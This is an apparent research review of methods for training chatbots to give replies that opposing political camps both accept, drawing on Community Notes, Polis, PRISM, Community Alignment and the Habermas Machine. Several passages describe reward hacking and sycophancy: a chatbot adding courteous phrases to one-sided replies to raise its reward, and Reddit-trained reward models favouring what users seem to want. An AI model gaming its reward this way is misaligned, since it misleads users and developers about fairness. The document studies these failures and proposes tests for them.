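Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since launched or tested similar systems. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) suggest using a predicted note intercept as the reward for training language models to write notes. The same could work for chatbot replies, but the algorithm can only place raters who have rated plenty of shared material, and Wojcik and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than ten ratings. A chatbot also has to give some reply, even if it is a refusal, whereas X can leave a post without a note if none appeals to both sides.

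### Where do the groups come from?

The minimum, the product and maximum equal approval all depend on who is in which group. In some conflicts the groups are obvious, and organisers can set them in advance. For example, Remesh has run discussions between Israelis and Palestinians. For a chatbot that answers Americans' political questions, the natural choice might be Democrats and Republicans, or liberals and conservatives.

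But people's opinions don't always follow party lines. Stray and colleagues analysed their participants' positions on 20 issues and found that the main division was between liberals and conservatives. Opinions on some issues, including labour unions and the death penalty, hardly fitted this division, however, and many participants took the liberal side on one issue and the conservative side on another. If a developer scored replies about the death penalty by party, each group would contain many people from both sides of the argument. The researchers therefore defined the sides separately for each issue, using one survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal.

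Goyal and colleagues defend using a single viewpoint factor in Community Notes by citing the US Congress, where one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes. Members of Congress are probably a poor guide to the public, since they usually vote with their party. A stronger argument is that the typical rater has rated less than 1% of notes, so a second factor might mostly pick up noise. In the original Birdwatch data, adding a second factor reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073.

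Polis finds its groups by clustering people's votes, so no one has to decide beforehand which divisions matter. It removes participants with fewer than seven votes and fills in each missing vote with the comment's average approval. It then reduces each person's votes to a point on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together. Finally, it divides the map into two to five clusters, choosing the number that separates people best.

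A comment's score can depend heavily on how participants are grouped. Blair and colleagues tried to reproduce Polis's scores for a conversation with 371 comments. Their scores matched almost exactly when they used Polis's own groups. But when they repeated the clustering themselves, following Polis's method as closely as they could, one comment's score changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main difference between the methods was that Polis updates its groups as votes come in, whereas they formed the groups once at the end.

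There may also be more than two sides, and somebody has to decide which ones count. Stray and colleagues suggest using a form of clustering. If a chatbot's reply has room for k positions, any group that largely agrees and makes up at least 1/k of the population would be guaranteed fair representation. With room for four positions, for example, this would cover any like-minded quarter of the population. The guarantee depends on how many people hold a position, regardless of how good its arguments are.

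### Using every disagreement

Blair and colleagues object to relying on any single division, because people who are on the same side of one question may be on opposite sides of the next. They propose three conditions for a bridging score:

- It depends only on the votes, not on who cast them.
- Duplicating every voter leaves it unchanged.
- If the same people vote on two sets of comments, a comment's score for the combined set is the average of its scores for the two sets, weighted by the number of comments in each.

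They prove that only one kind of rule satisfies all three. Such a rule uses each comment in turn to divide the voters into those who approve of it and those who do not. It scores how well the comment being scored does across each division, then averages the results.

The three conditions do not determine how to score a single division. The minimum and the product are two ways to do so, and they reflect different ideas of bridging. Blair and colleagues imagine 100 voters in groups of 70 and 30, and a comment that 60 of them approve. Those 60 could come from the two groups in different proportions.

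| Approvers in the group of 70 | Approvers in the group of 30 | Approval rates | Minimum | Product | Pairs of approvers from opposite groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 18 | 60% and 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 756 |
| 30 | 30 | 43% and 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 900 |

The minimum scores the first split higher, where both groups approve at the same rate, while the product scores the second higher, where the same number of people approve in each group. For a chatbot, the first seems closer to what bridging should mean, because in the second most of the larger group disapproves. The second has more pairs of approvers from opposite groups, which could matter more on a platform meant to connect as many opponents as possible.

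Each idea leads to its own measure. The first measure, pairwise disagreement, follows the product and scores a division as

4 · w(1 − w) · s₁ · s₂

This is proportional to the number of cross-group pairs in the table. Averaging it over all divisions amounts to finding, for every pair of people who approve of a comment, the share of all comments on which the two voted differently, and then adding up these shares. A comment gets a high score if many people approve of it and those people often voted differently on other comments.

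Blair and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant multiplier, this is the only formula with three properties. It ranks comments as the product does whenever the group sizes are fixed. Halving both groups' approval rates cuts the score to a quarter, as it does for the product. The score depends only on how many people approve in each group, not on how the disapprovers are split between the groups. The product lacks this third property. With 30 approvers in each group, the product is 0.43 if the groups have 70 and 30 members but 0.36 if they have 50 each.

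The factor w(1 − w) also gives more weight to even divisions. A comment that splits voters 95 to 5 counts about a fifth as much as one that splits them 50 to 50.

The other measure, the p-mean, belongs to the same family of welfare functions as before, with p = 1 − α. p can be at most 1 because larger values would reward unequal approval. The measure follows from three conditions of its own, one of which is that a given number of approvers scores highest when both groups approve at the same rate. When p is minus infinity, the p-mean becomes the minimum, and group sizes no longer matter. Each way of dividing people into groups then has equal weight, so the few people who rejected one very popular comment can lower the scores of many others.

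Both measures depend on which comments people submit. If someone adds ten near-copies of a comment about taxes, the division over taxes counts about ten times as much. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to comments that moderators or a language model judge to be platitudes or off-topic. Neither measure can distinguish a population with two hostile blocs from one with many scattered opinions, because both compare comments only two at a time.

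The measures sometimes ranked candidates differently when applied to surveys in which French voters could approve of as many presidential candidates as they liked. In 2007, the two new measures, pairwise disagreement and the minimum version of the p-mean, both put the centrist François Bayrou first. Polis's method ranked him eleventh of twelve because of how its clusters happened to divide the voters. In 2002, pairwise disagreement put Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval. The p-mean and Polis's method both put Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, who had only 30% approval but whose supporters had more varied opinions.

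### When most votes are missing

In a typical Polis conversation, participants vote on only about 15% of the comments. To test how missing votes affect the measures, Blair and colleagues hid some of the French votes, ranked the candidates again, and compared the result with the ranking from all the votes. They did this 20 times at each level of missing data.

With votes hidden at random, the rankings from pairwise disagreement and the p-mean stayed close to the originals, while Polis's method did noticeably worse once more than half the votes were missing. A second test imitated how Polis chooses which comments to show, which gives some comments many more votes than others. With few votes, the ranking from Polis's method tended to run opposite to its original ranking, probably because the method depends entirely on one clustering step and the clusters are unreliable with so little data.

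The test measures whether a ranking is stable, not whether it is right, because each method was compared only with its own full-data ranking. The advantage was smaller for the top position, which matters most to a developer who wants one good reply. In the 2002 data, the p-mean was no better than Polis's method at finding its own winner. Pairwise disagreement did best overall.

Blair and colleagues also prove that the number of voters needed for an accurate estimate grows only with the logarithm of the number of comments. But their formula is extremely conservative, so the experiments are a better guide to how many voters the measures need. One of their examples is a conversation about Seattle's minimum wage, with 54 comments and 339 voters who cast 15.7% of the possible votes. Even if every comment had received votes at that rate, the formula would require more than a billion voters to estimate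 a pairwise disagreement score to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

Ratings of chatbot replies can be far sparser than this. Each participant in the study by Stray and colleagues rated four of 1,600 replies, or 0.25%. Using every disagreement requires people who have rated both replies in a pair, and the study's 7,434 participants could have done so for at most 3.5% of the possible pairs. Developers who want to use these measures would have to show raters many of the same replies. Otherwise they have to ask raters directly where they stand, as that study did.

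## What are raters asked, and how are respect and nuance measured?

Stray and colleagues first asked participants where they stood on an issue. Each participant then read one reply, without knowing which model had written it, and rated their agreement with seven statements. Two of these were "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair". Three others were about bias, how well the reply summarised the issue, and whether it included the participant's own view. The last two were about whether the participant trusted the model and would use it again.

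The five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", counted as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. An approval score of 0.5 could therefore mean that everyone on a side was indifferent to the reply, or that half strongly approved of it and half strongly disapproved.

About 19 people rated each of the 1,600 replies, or nine or ten per side if the sides were equally large. If one rater had answered "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree", their side's score for that reply would have risen by about 0.1. The data are therefore better for comparing kinds of reply than individual replies. Each kind, such as two-sided replies or Grok's default replies, has about 186 ratings per issue, spread over ten prompts.

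Answers to the seven statements were correlated. Stray and colleagues cite similar findings from research on news, where ratings of accuracy, fairness, completeness and honesty seem to reflect a single overall judgement. Ratings of respect might also reflect an overall judgement of the reply, so a developer who wants to know whether a reply treats opponents decently may have to look at its wording as well as its ratings.

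### PRISM: everyone asks a different question

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations, recorded in late 2023, between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first completed a survey about their background, values and how they thought an AI should behave. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them, and two about something that divides people in their community or country.

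Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it, because people who see their earlier scores tend to adjust later ones to fit. The conversation then continued with the participant's favourite model, which wrote two replies to each new message.

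A slider records how strongly somebody prefers one reply to another, which a simple choice does not. However, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that slider scores are harder to compare between people than rankings are.

Because PRISM links every score to a person, Kirk and colleagues could test how the choice of raters affects everyone else. They repeatedly let 100 American participants choose a single chatbot for the whole US sample. Compared with representative groups, all-white groups tended to choose chatbots that the sample as a whole rated higher but non-white participants rated lower. A developer who saw only pooled ratings would have missed the lower ratings from non-white participants. Even the most popular chatbot had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among those shown.

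In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts and the models answered them live, so each reply has only one rating, from the person who asked. This means we can't calculate a reply's approval rate on either side of an issue. Even when participants asked nearly the same thing, as seven religious and seven non-religious participants did in one cluster of prompts about whether God exists, they rated different replies.

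Averaging a model's ratings within each group does not fully solve this. Kirk and colleagues point out that if men asked more questions about aliens, and GPT-4 handled that subject badly, men would rate GPT-4 lower than women would, even if both wanted the same things from a reply. The models were also told to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room to explain two sides of an argument.

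### Replies that are too alike

Raters' choices can reveal a disagreement only if the replies they compare differ on that point. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want the chatbot to mention their faith, and others would prefer a secular answer. If all the candidate replies are secular, the raters' choices cannot show this difference.

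A team at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose the best of four replies. For most prompts, the replies varied along one of two scales that explain much of the variation in answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One scale runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise personal autonomy.

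People's choices varied widely on both scales in every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned secular and self-expressive, and they matched only 41% of human preferences.

Developers usually generate each candidate reply independently, with some randomness in word choice. When the models wrote four replies this way, the set included at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented reply 30% of the time. Adjusting the randomness did not reliably fix this, because a model can vary its wording while still expressing the same values.

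As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose having one model write all four replies together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. The method raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, although the instruction did not mention tradition or survival.

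They also tested whether the change affects what a chatbot can learn. They compared three sets of replies to PRISM's prompts: independent replies from one model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and replies that one model was told to write together. A language model marked which reply in each pair better fitted a given value, and the researchers fine-tuned chatbots on those choices. With independent replies, whether from one model or 21, the fine-tuned chatbots expressed the value better than the chatbot did before fine-tuning only about half the time, no better than chance. With the replies written together, they did so around 70–90% of the time.

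Zhang and colleagues then used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. In each comparison, a rater picks the best of four replies. Raters explained 44% of their choices in writing, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of replies.

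| | PRISM | Community Alignment | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 3,603 people in five countries | 7,434 people in the US |
| Source of prompts | The raters | The raters and the researchers | Reddit posts |
| Judgement | A score from 1 to 100 for each reply | The best of four replies | Agreement with seven statements |
| People who judged the same reply | 1 | 10 or more for 2,582 prompts | About 19 |
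| Rater's position on the issue | Not recorded | Only general political leaning | Recorded |

Community Alignment has shared replies, which PRISM lacks, but Stray and colleagues could not use it because it does not include political prompts. Asking raters only for the best of four replies, as it does, would also be a problem for bridging. Suppose five supporters and five opponents of moving police money to social services each choose from four replies. The supporters might all pick the reply in favour and the opponents the reply against. Nobody would pick the two-sided reply, even if all ten approved of it. More varied candidates make this outcome more likely, because each camp can find a reply that closely fits its view. To find out that everyone accepts the two-sided reply, a developer has to ask people about every reply, or at least have them rank all four.

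### Measuring manner from the words

In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm to score text, from its wording alone, on how much willingness it shows to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. Hedges such as "perhaps", statements of agreement, and acknowledgements such as "I understand that" raise the score. Negations and words of explanation such as "because", which can sound argumentative, lower it.

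The researchers tested the measure on several kinds of disagreement. Government executives discussed contentious policies in pairs, and others saw those with higher scores as better teammates and advisers. Partners could also recognise receptiveness, but the executives' ratings of themselves did not predict how others saw them. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. In a final study, people who followed a "receptiveness recipe" based on the algorithm were more attractive partners for future work, and their messages seemed more persuasive.

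This is good evidence that the measure captures something real about arguments between people. Teaching slides from Harvard Kennedy School also report that it agrees closely with human judgements. But one of their examples shows why a high score is not the same as fairness. A message about confrontations with police, which scores in the 2nd percentile for receptiveness, argues that when police feel unsafe in dangerous neighbourhoods, residents lose their protection. The message scores badly because of how it makes this argument. A fair reply about police funding would still need to include a version of the argument, because many opponents of the budget shift believe it.

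The measure also assumes a conversation between people who disagree, but a chatbot usually talks to one user, with the other side absent. "I understand why you want to cut police funding" is receptive when written to someone you disagree with, but when a chatbot writes it to a user who supports the cuts, it may simply be flattery. A developer could instead measure how receptive a reply is to the side the user disagrees with. Receptive messages also seem more persuasive, so a polite chatbot could be a better advocate for one side than a rude one.

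According to the Harvard slides, people told by researchers to sound receptive often become polite and formal instead of engaging with what the other person thinks. A chatbot instructed to be respectful might make the same mistake. *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict* defines receptiveness as using language to demonstrate thoughtful engagement, and recommends changing people's behaviour instead of their inner states. This approach suits chatbots because developers can judge a reply's wording without knowing whether the model has any attitude towards the people it describes.

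Google's subsidiary Jigsaw built classifiers for a wider range of qualities. Websites use its Perspective API to score comments, and the tool was originally built to detect toxic language. In April 2024 Jigsaw added what it called experimental "bridging attributes". Hi-Network's *Google's Jigsaw subsidiary adds AI tools to build a nicer internet* (2024) mentions nuance, curiosity, reasoning, personal stories, and "deference or appreciation", Jigsaw's description of respect. Perrigo's *Google's Jigsaw expands Perspective API* lists seven attributes, including the other two, compassion and affinity.

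For each attribute, the service returns a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely a reader is to perceive that attribute in the comment. A comment can therefore get a high nuance score without describing both sides accurately.

Readers may also disagree about whether a reply is respectful or nuanced. "Reasonable people differ on this" may sound respectful to one person and insulting to another who thinks the issue has only one defensible side. A classifier trained on everyone's labels together could learn the larger group's idea of respect. It would be safer to collect labels from each side and check whether the classifier predicts both sets equally well.

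Developers can use these scores only until 31 December 2026, which Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. The announcement offers no direct help with moving to a replacement.

### Votes from ordinary use

Careful ratings are expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education, while social-media users judge each other's comments for free. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities, using the comments' scores as the signal. They counted a comment as successful if it scored at least 40% as high as the comment it answered, so that comments in small communities could succeed too. The model told successful comments from unsuccessful ones 71% of the time.

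A Reddit score is roughly upvotes minus downvotes. A comment with 100 upvotes and no downvotes has the same score as one with 400 upvotes and 300 downvotes, although the second is far more divisive. Publishing the two numbers separately would help, but readers still couldn't tell whether the 100 upvotes came from both political sides. Community Notes can estimate this because it links each rating to the rater's past ratings.

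Scott and Roberts point out that online communities often bring together people with similar views, who may reward agreement more than accuracy. Adjusting for a community's size does not correct for its politics. A comment in favour of cutting police budgets might do well in a left-leaning community, and the opposite comment in a right-leaning one. A reward model trained on both could learn to favour whatever the people in the surrounding conversation seem to want, which is closer to sycophancy than to bridging.

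The researchers used their reward model to train several small language models. Most improved slightly at tasks that depend on social cues, such as recognising humour. One model with seven billion parameters went from 0.512 to 0.528 on a humour test. Factual accuracy fell in every condition, including when the models were trained on ordinary chat prompts and Reddit influenced them only through the reward model. Scott and Roberts conclude that the problem lies in the votes themselves, not just in the quality of Reddit's text.

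Giving the reward model extra information about Reddit improved its predictions of Reddit scores but made the chatbots trained with it worse. Scott and Roberts suspect that the extra information offers shortcuts, such as learning which communities vote generously, that don't help elsewhere.

### When people know each other's politics

Developers who want to score approval by camp need to know each rater's camp, but they can keep it from the other raters. Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, tested how knowing each other's party affects people who work together on political material. They recruited 432 Democrats and Republicans to write notes that added context to misleading political posts. Each person first wrote a note alone, then discussed it with a partner in an online chat and agreed on a joint version.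 Some pairs belonged to the same party and others did not. Partners were shown each other's party in half of the experimental conditions.

A panel of experts and 1,610 Democrats and Republicans then rated the notes' helpfulness from 0 to 10. The table shows how much more helpful the joint notes were than the ones people had written alone.

| Who rated the notes | Gain when party was hidden | Gain when party was visible |
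|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Democrats | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Republicans | 0.54 | −0.04 |

Revealing the partner's party eliminated most of the benefit in the experts' ratings and all of it in the other raters' ratings. This happened in both same-party and mixed pairs, so hostility between opponents cannot fully explain it. Pairs who knew each other's party also added less text when they revised their notes, but the difference in helpfulness remained after the researchers controlled for length and links.

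Some of the gains may come from practice, since everyone wrote alone before writing with a partner. Practice would not explain the difference between the two conditions, because both used the same order. Mixed pairs improved their notes more than pairs of Republicans did on posts from Republican accounts (by 0.78 compared with 0.11), but the make-up of the pair made no clear difference on posts from Democratic accounts.

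The experiment studied writers, so it does not show that raters would behave the same way, but it is a reason to keep raters' politics private and perhaps to be careful about when to ask. Stray and colleagues asked for people's positions just before showing them a reply, which might have encouraged some to judge it as partisans. If people are asked afterwards, though, the reply could change the position they report. Developers could randomise the order to see whether it matters.

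### Can a reward model learn politeness without fairness?

Even if raters reward fairness, a reward model may learn something else that tends to accompany it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) investigated this in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, using PRISM and the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained the same small reward model 25 times on data from different subsets of the raters. Each pair of replies was included in 20 of these training runs and left out of the other five, so they could compare how well the model predicted a rater's choice with and without training on that pair.

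They then labelled the replies automatically for 84 features, including politeness, emotion, length, hedging and refusal, and added information about the raters and the models. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the reward model's success or failure. The table gives the average size of these contributions for pairs not used in training, and only the relative sizes matter.

| Feature | PRISM | Community Alignment |
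|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the reply | 0.44 | – |
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal, hedging and similar behaviours | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| How strong the human preference was | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| The rater's background | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Politeness | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Hedging alone | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Politeness and hedging had only small effects. Much larger effects came from which of the 21 models wrote the reply in PRISM, and from who the rater was in Community Alignment. The rater effect came mainly from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom joined in a later round of recruitment. Both effects reflect how researchers assembled the data, so a reward model that relies on them is unlikely to do well on other data.

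The figures measure how much a feature helps to explain when the reward model predicts correctly, not how much reward it gives for that feature, so they do not show that reward models ignore politeness. In Community Alignment, predictions were somewhat more accurate when the reply that people had chosen was the more polite one, which suggests that the reward model slightly favoured polite replies. The labels came from automatic classifiers, which make mistakes, and the analysis shows associations, not causes.

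People often prefer longer replies, so the reward models learned to favour length as a shortcut. They could predict the cases where someone had chosen the shorter reply mostly by memorising them. Polite wording could become a shortcut too. If most of the fair replies in the training data are also polite, a preference for fairness and a preference for politeness explain the choices equally well. Phrases such as "I understand your concern" are easier to detect than a missing argument, so a reward model may rely on the phrases.

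A chatbot trained on that reward model could improve its score by adding such phrases to a one-sided reply. It might politely write that many thoughtful people have concerns about moving police money, without saying what those concerns are, and then explain only why the city should move it.

A developer could check for this by writing four versions of a reply: one-sided and plain, one-sided and courteous, two-sided and plain, and two-sided and courteous. Supporters and opponents would rate all four, and the reward model would score them. If courtesy raised the one-sided reply's reward but hardly changed opponents' approval, the reward model would have learned to reward courtesy instead of fairness.

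Such tests matter most on contested topics, where the reward models struggled. The models predicted users' preferences only moderately well for one group of reply pairs in PRISM, even after training on them. These pairs typically included replies that took a position on controversial political questions. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the models had difficulty because the preferred reply depends on the user's own stance.

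### Simulated raters

Having a language model play a supporter or an opponent would be much cheaper than recruiting people from both sides. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they tested their sampling method, using GPT-4o to decide which of two replies better fitted a value such as tradition or self-expression. On 120 pairs of PRISM replies, GPT-4o agreed with their hand labels 85.8% of the time for traditional versus secular values and 78.3% of the time for survival versus self-expression. On replies from their international survey, agreement ranged from 80% to 91%, depending on the language and the scale.

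These results show that a language model can usually recognise a value in a text but has more trouble predicting what a person with that value would choose. This is because most survey participants did not consistently choose replies from one end of a scale, and their averages clustered around the middle. A simulated traditionalist who always picks the most traditional reply is therefore more extreme than most real people.

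Mistakes by simulated raters also make groups look less united than they are. Suppose 80% of a group prefers reply A to reply B, and the simulation randomly gets each person's choice wrong 21.7% of the time, which is the error rate for survival versus self-expression. Only 67% of the simulated choices will then favor A.

Simulation errors are more serious for bridging when their rate differs between the groups. Suppose 80% of supporters and 80% of opponents approve of a reply about police funding, but the simulation is wrong about 10% of supporters and 25% of opponents. Its estimates of approval will be 74% for supporters and 65% for opponents. A developer who trains the chatbot to raise the lower figure would make it favour opponents, even though both groups already approved of the reply equally.

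Zhang and colleagues used the same AI judge to choose the training replies and to evaluate the trained chatbots. This is reasonable for comparing ways of producing candidate replies, because the judge's errors affect every method. But the success rates of 70–90% are based on the judge's verdicts, so they do not show that people who hold those values would prefer the new replies.

Kirk and colleagues suggest using PRISM to calibrate AI judges against a more diverse group of people. For political approval, the ratings from Stray and colleagues would be a better test, since they include both sides' opinions of the same replies. A developer could ask a model to predict both sides' scores for replies it has not seen and measure its errors separately for each side. A model that predicts the overall average perfectly could still be useless for bridging if it overestimates one side's approval and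 underestimates the other's by the same amount.

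## How is a model trained on ratings from opposed groups?

Developers can use ratings from opposed groups in two ways. They can have a model write several drafts and show users the one that a reward model predicts both sides will like best. Or they can train the model to write that kind of reply on its first draft. The first method is older and simpler, but it requires more computation for every reply and can only choose among drafts the model already knows how to write.

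### Statements for a small group

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues tried to get a language model to write statements that everyone in a small group could endorse. They wrote 152 questions about British policy, used a model to generate thousands more, and kept 2,922 after removing those likely to attract extreme or discriminatory answers. Altogether, 3,211 people took part in 746 groups of four or five.

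Every member of a group first wrote a short opinion on the question. The system then worked in three steps:

1. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, read the question and the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements.
2. A reward model read the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and predicted how strongly that member would agree. It repeated this for every member and candidate, which makes 80 predictions for a group of five.
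3. A welfare function combined the predictions for each candidate, and the group saw the one with the highest result.

In one example, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. The first wanted lower limits because of pollution and road deaths, the second wanted them only in some built-up areas, and the third thought the limits were mostly fine. The statement called current limits appropriate, but asked for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. Each person could find part of their view in it, but it didn't propose the lower limits that two of them wanted in at least some places.

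Participants rated candidate statements for quality and for agreement on separate seven-point scales. The researchers fine-tuned Chinchilla to imitate 3,880 statements that people considered well written, whatever position the statements took. They trained the reward model on the agreement ratings, using 10,434 pairs of statements that the same person had rated at least two points apart. If they had also chosen Chinchilla's examples by agreement, its drafts would have become more alike and the reward model would have had less to choose from.

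Participants preferred the resulting statements to those of an ordinary prompted Chinchilla in more than 70% of comparisons. The full system also beat the fine-tuned model without the selection step, but by a much smaller margin. People preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion from another member of the group 65% of the time, or about 60% on unfamiliar topics. This is a fairly easy test, because the people who wrote the opinions were not trying to find a consensus. Agreement on questions that split a group at the start is a more direct measure. In 41% of those cases, at least one of the system's statements won at least some agreement from every member.

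The statements were also specific to their groups. For some statements, the researchers left out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. Those members agreed with the statements about half a point less on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality similarly.

### When does the choice of rule matter?

The choice of welfare function made no reliable difference to agreement in this study. In the only statistically significant comparison, and contrary to expectation, statements chosen for the highest average did better on minimum agreement than statements chosen for the highest minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest that choosing by the average already helps the least satisfied member, so the rules tend to favour the same statements.

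Errors in the reward model could also hide a difference. Averaging five predictions cancels much of their error, but the minimum depends on just one. A candidate can have the highest predicted minimum only because the reward model overestimated how much its strongest critic would like it.

This null result does not show that the rules are interchangeable, because all 16 candidates were attempts at consensus and about half of the questions had not divided the group. The rules select different candidates when a majority strongly likes a statement that everyone else strongly dislikes, and Chinchilla probably wrote few statements like that. For a developer who selects from a few conciliatory drafts, better drafts and more accurate predictions are likely to matter more than the choice of rule. But reinforcement learning can change a chatbot's behaviour much more than selecting among 16 drafts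 can. A chatbot trained on the average could learn to write replies that would score poorly under the minimum, and this experiment could not detect that.

### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind named its next version after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. The system still wrote candidate statements and predicted each group member's reaction, but it added a second round. Members ranked a few statements, criticized the winner in writing, and then ranked new versions revised in response to the criticisms.

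In the main comparison with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but members still endorsed the machine's more after the researchers adjusted for length.

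That is a modest lead over amateurs, and the experiment did not include professional mediators. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

The round of criticism had a clearer effect. In three sets of experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might like whatever they see last, so the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine ignored them for some of the new statements. Members ranked the statements that used the criticisms above those that ignored them. Criticism also gave the minority more influence. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its weight, measured by comparing the texts' positions, was 29% in the first statement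 and 36% in the revised one.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population, and found similarly high endorsement. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the team, attributes most of the system's success to its selection step, where the system predicts how each member would rank the candidates and then simulates an election.

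The election uses rankings instead of scores because scores would have to be comparable between people. Rankings also prevent people from gaining influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel. The machine uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings. Under this voting rule, a statement wins if it would beat every other statement in a head-to-head majority vote, and adding exact copies of a statement does not split its vote.

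This rule again favors the largest group, because even a slight majority can override everybody else, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*. They propose giving each group veto power in proportion to its size. A group that makes up a share t of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer a share of more than 1 − t of the possible statements to it.

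In the earlier example of four replies about police funding, 60% of raters rank the reply in favour first and the reply against last, and 40% do the reverse. Both groups rank the two-sided reply second and the refusal third.

| Reply | Who can block it | Share of replies they all prefer | Share they need to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | The 40% | 75% | 60% |
| Two-sided | Nobody | – | – |
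| Refusal | Everyone together | 25% | 0% |
| Against | The 60% | 75% | 40% |

The Schulze method would choose the reply that argues in favour, while the veto rule leaves only the two-sided reply. So rankings can support bridging, as long as the rule for combining them protects minorities.

The veto rule also depends on which statements count as possible. Chooi and colleagues define this by how often a language model produces each statement, so a minority can easily block an insult that the model rarely writes. The choice of model therefore affects how much power each group has. In their experiments with simulated voters, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that performed badly under the veto rule. Language models asked to write a common-ground statement usually did well, but they did much worse when they were poorly matched to the population.

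### From a group to a stranger

Both DeepMind systems receive an opinion from every member of the group they write for. A chatbot typically has a question from one person and no information about who else might object to the answer.

A developer could replace the missing group with a panel. Suppose 100 supporters and 100 opponents of redirecting police funding each write a paragraph about their views. For any draft reply, a reward model could predict how each panel member would rate it, average the predictions within each camp, and return the lower average. The developer could use that number as the reward when training the chatbot, without knowing the user's politics. Because the predictions are based on written opinions instead of party labels, they could also reflect differences within a camp.

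However, the reward model would need new training data. DeepMind asked participants whether they agreed with a statement written on the group's behalf, but people can approve of a chatbot's reply without agreeing with it. A reply also cannot be tailored to a panel of 200 people as closely as a statement can be tailored to five, and participants whose opinions DeepMind left out were less satisfied.

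The second round is even harder to carry over. Group members could object to a statement and see it change, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that some may have endorsed the result because they thought that the process was fair. Someone who asks a chatbot a question has taken part in no such process. (According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), critics also dispute whether mediation should aim for consensus at all.)

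### Learning from Community Notes

Community Notes already has a large panel of raters with known viewpoints. Li and colleagues proposed using this panel's ratings to train language models on a predicted note intercept, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various kinds of rater would rate a new note, and the developer would calculate the intercept from those predictions. Li and colleagues also suggested rewarding unusual styles and approaches, because a model trained only to maximize the predicted intercept would quickly start to produce bland notes.

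The intercept is a less demanding reward than it may seem. If left-leaning raters have a viewpoint factor of −1, right-leaning raters have +1, and everyone is equally lenient, then apart from the small effect of the penalties the formula gives

i_n = (left rating + right rating) / 2 − μ

Here the two ratings are each side's average. They count equally even if one side has far more raters, so a side can't win just by being larger. But a gain on one side fully offsets an equal loss on the other. For example, with μ at 0.5, a reply that one side rates 1.0 and the other rates 0.3 has an intercept of 0.15, which is higher than the 0.10 for a reply that both sides rate 0.6.

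X avoids this problem by showing only notes above a threshold. With the original threshold of 0.40 and the same μ, the two ratings must average at least 0.9, so neither can be below 0.8. A training reward has no threshold unless the developer adds one. For a chatbot, it would be safer to reward the lower of the two sides' predicted ratings.

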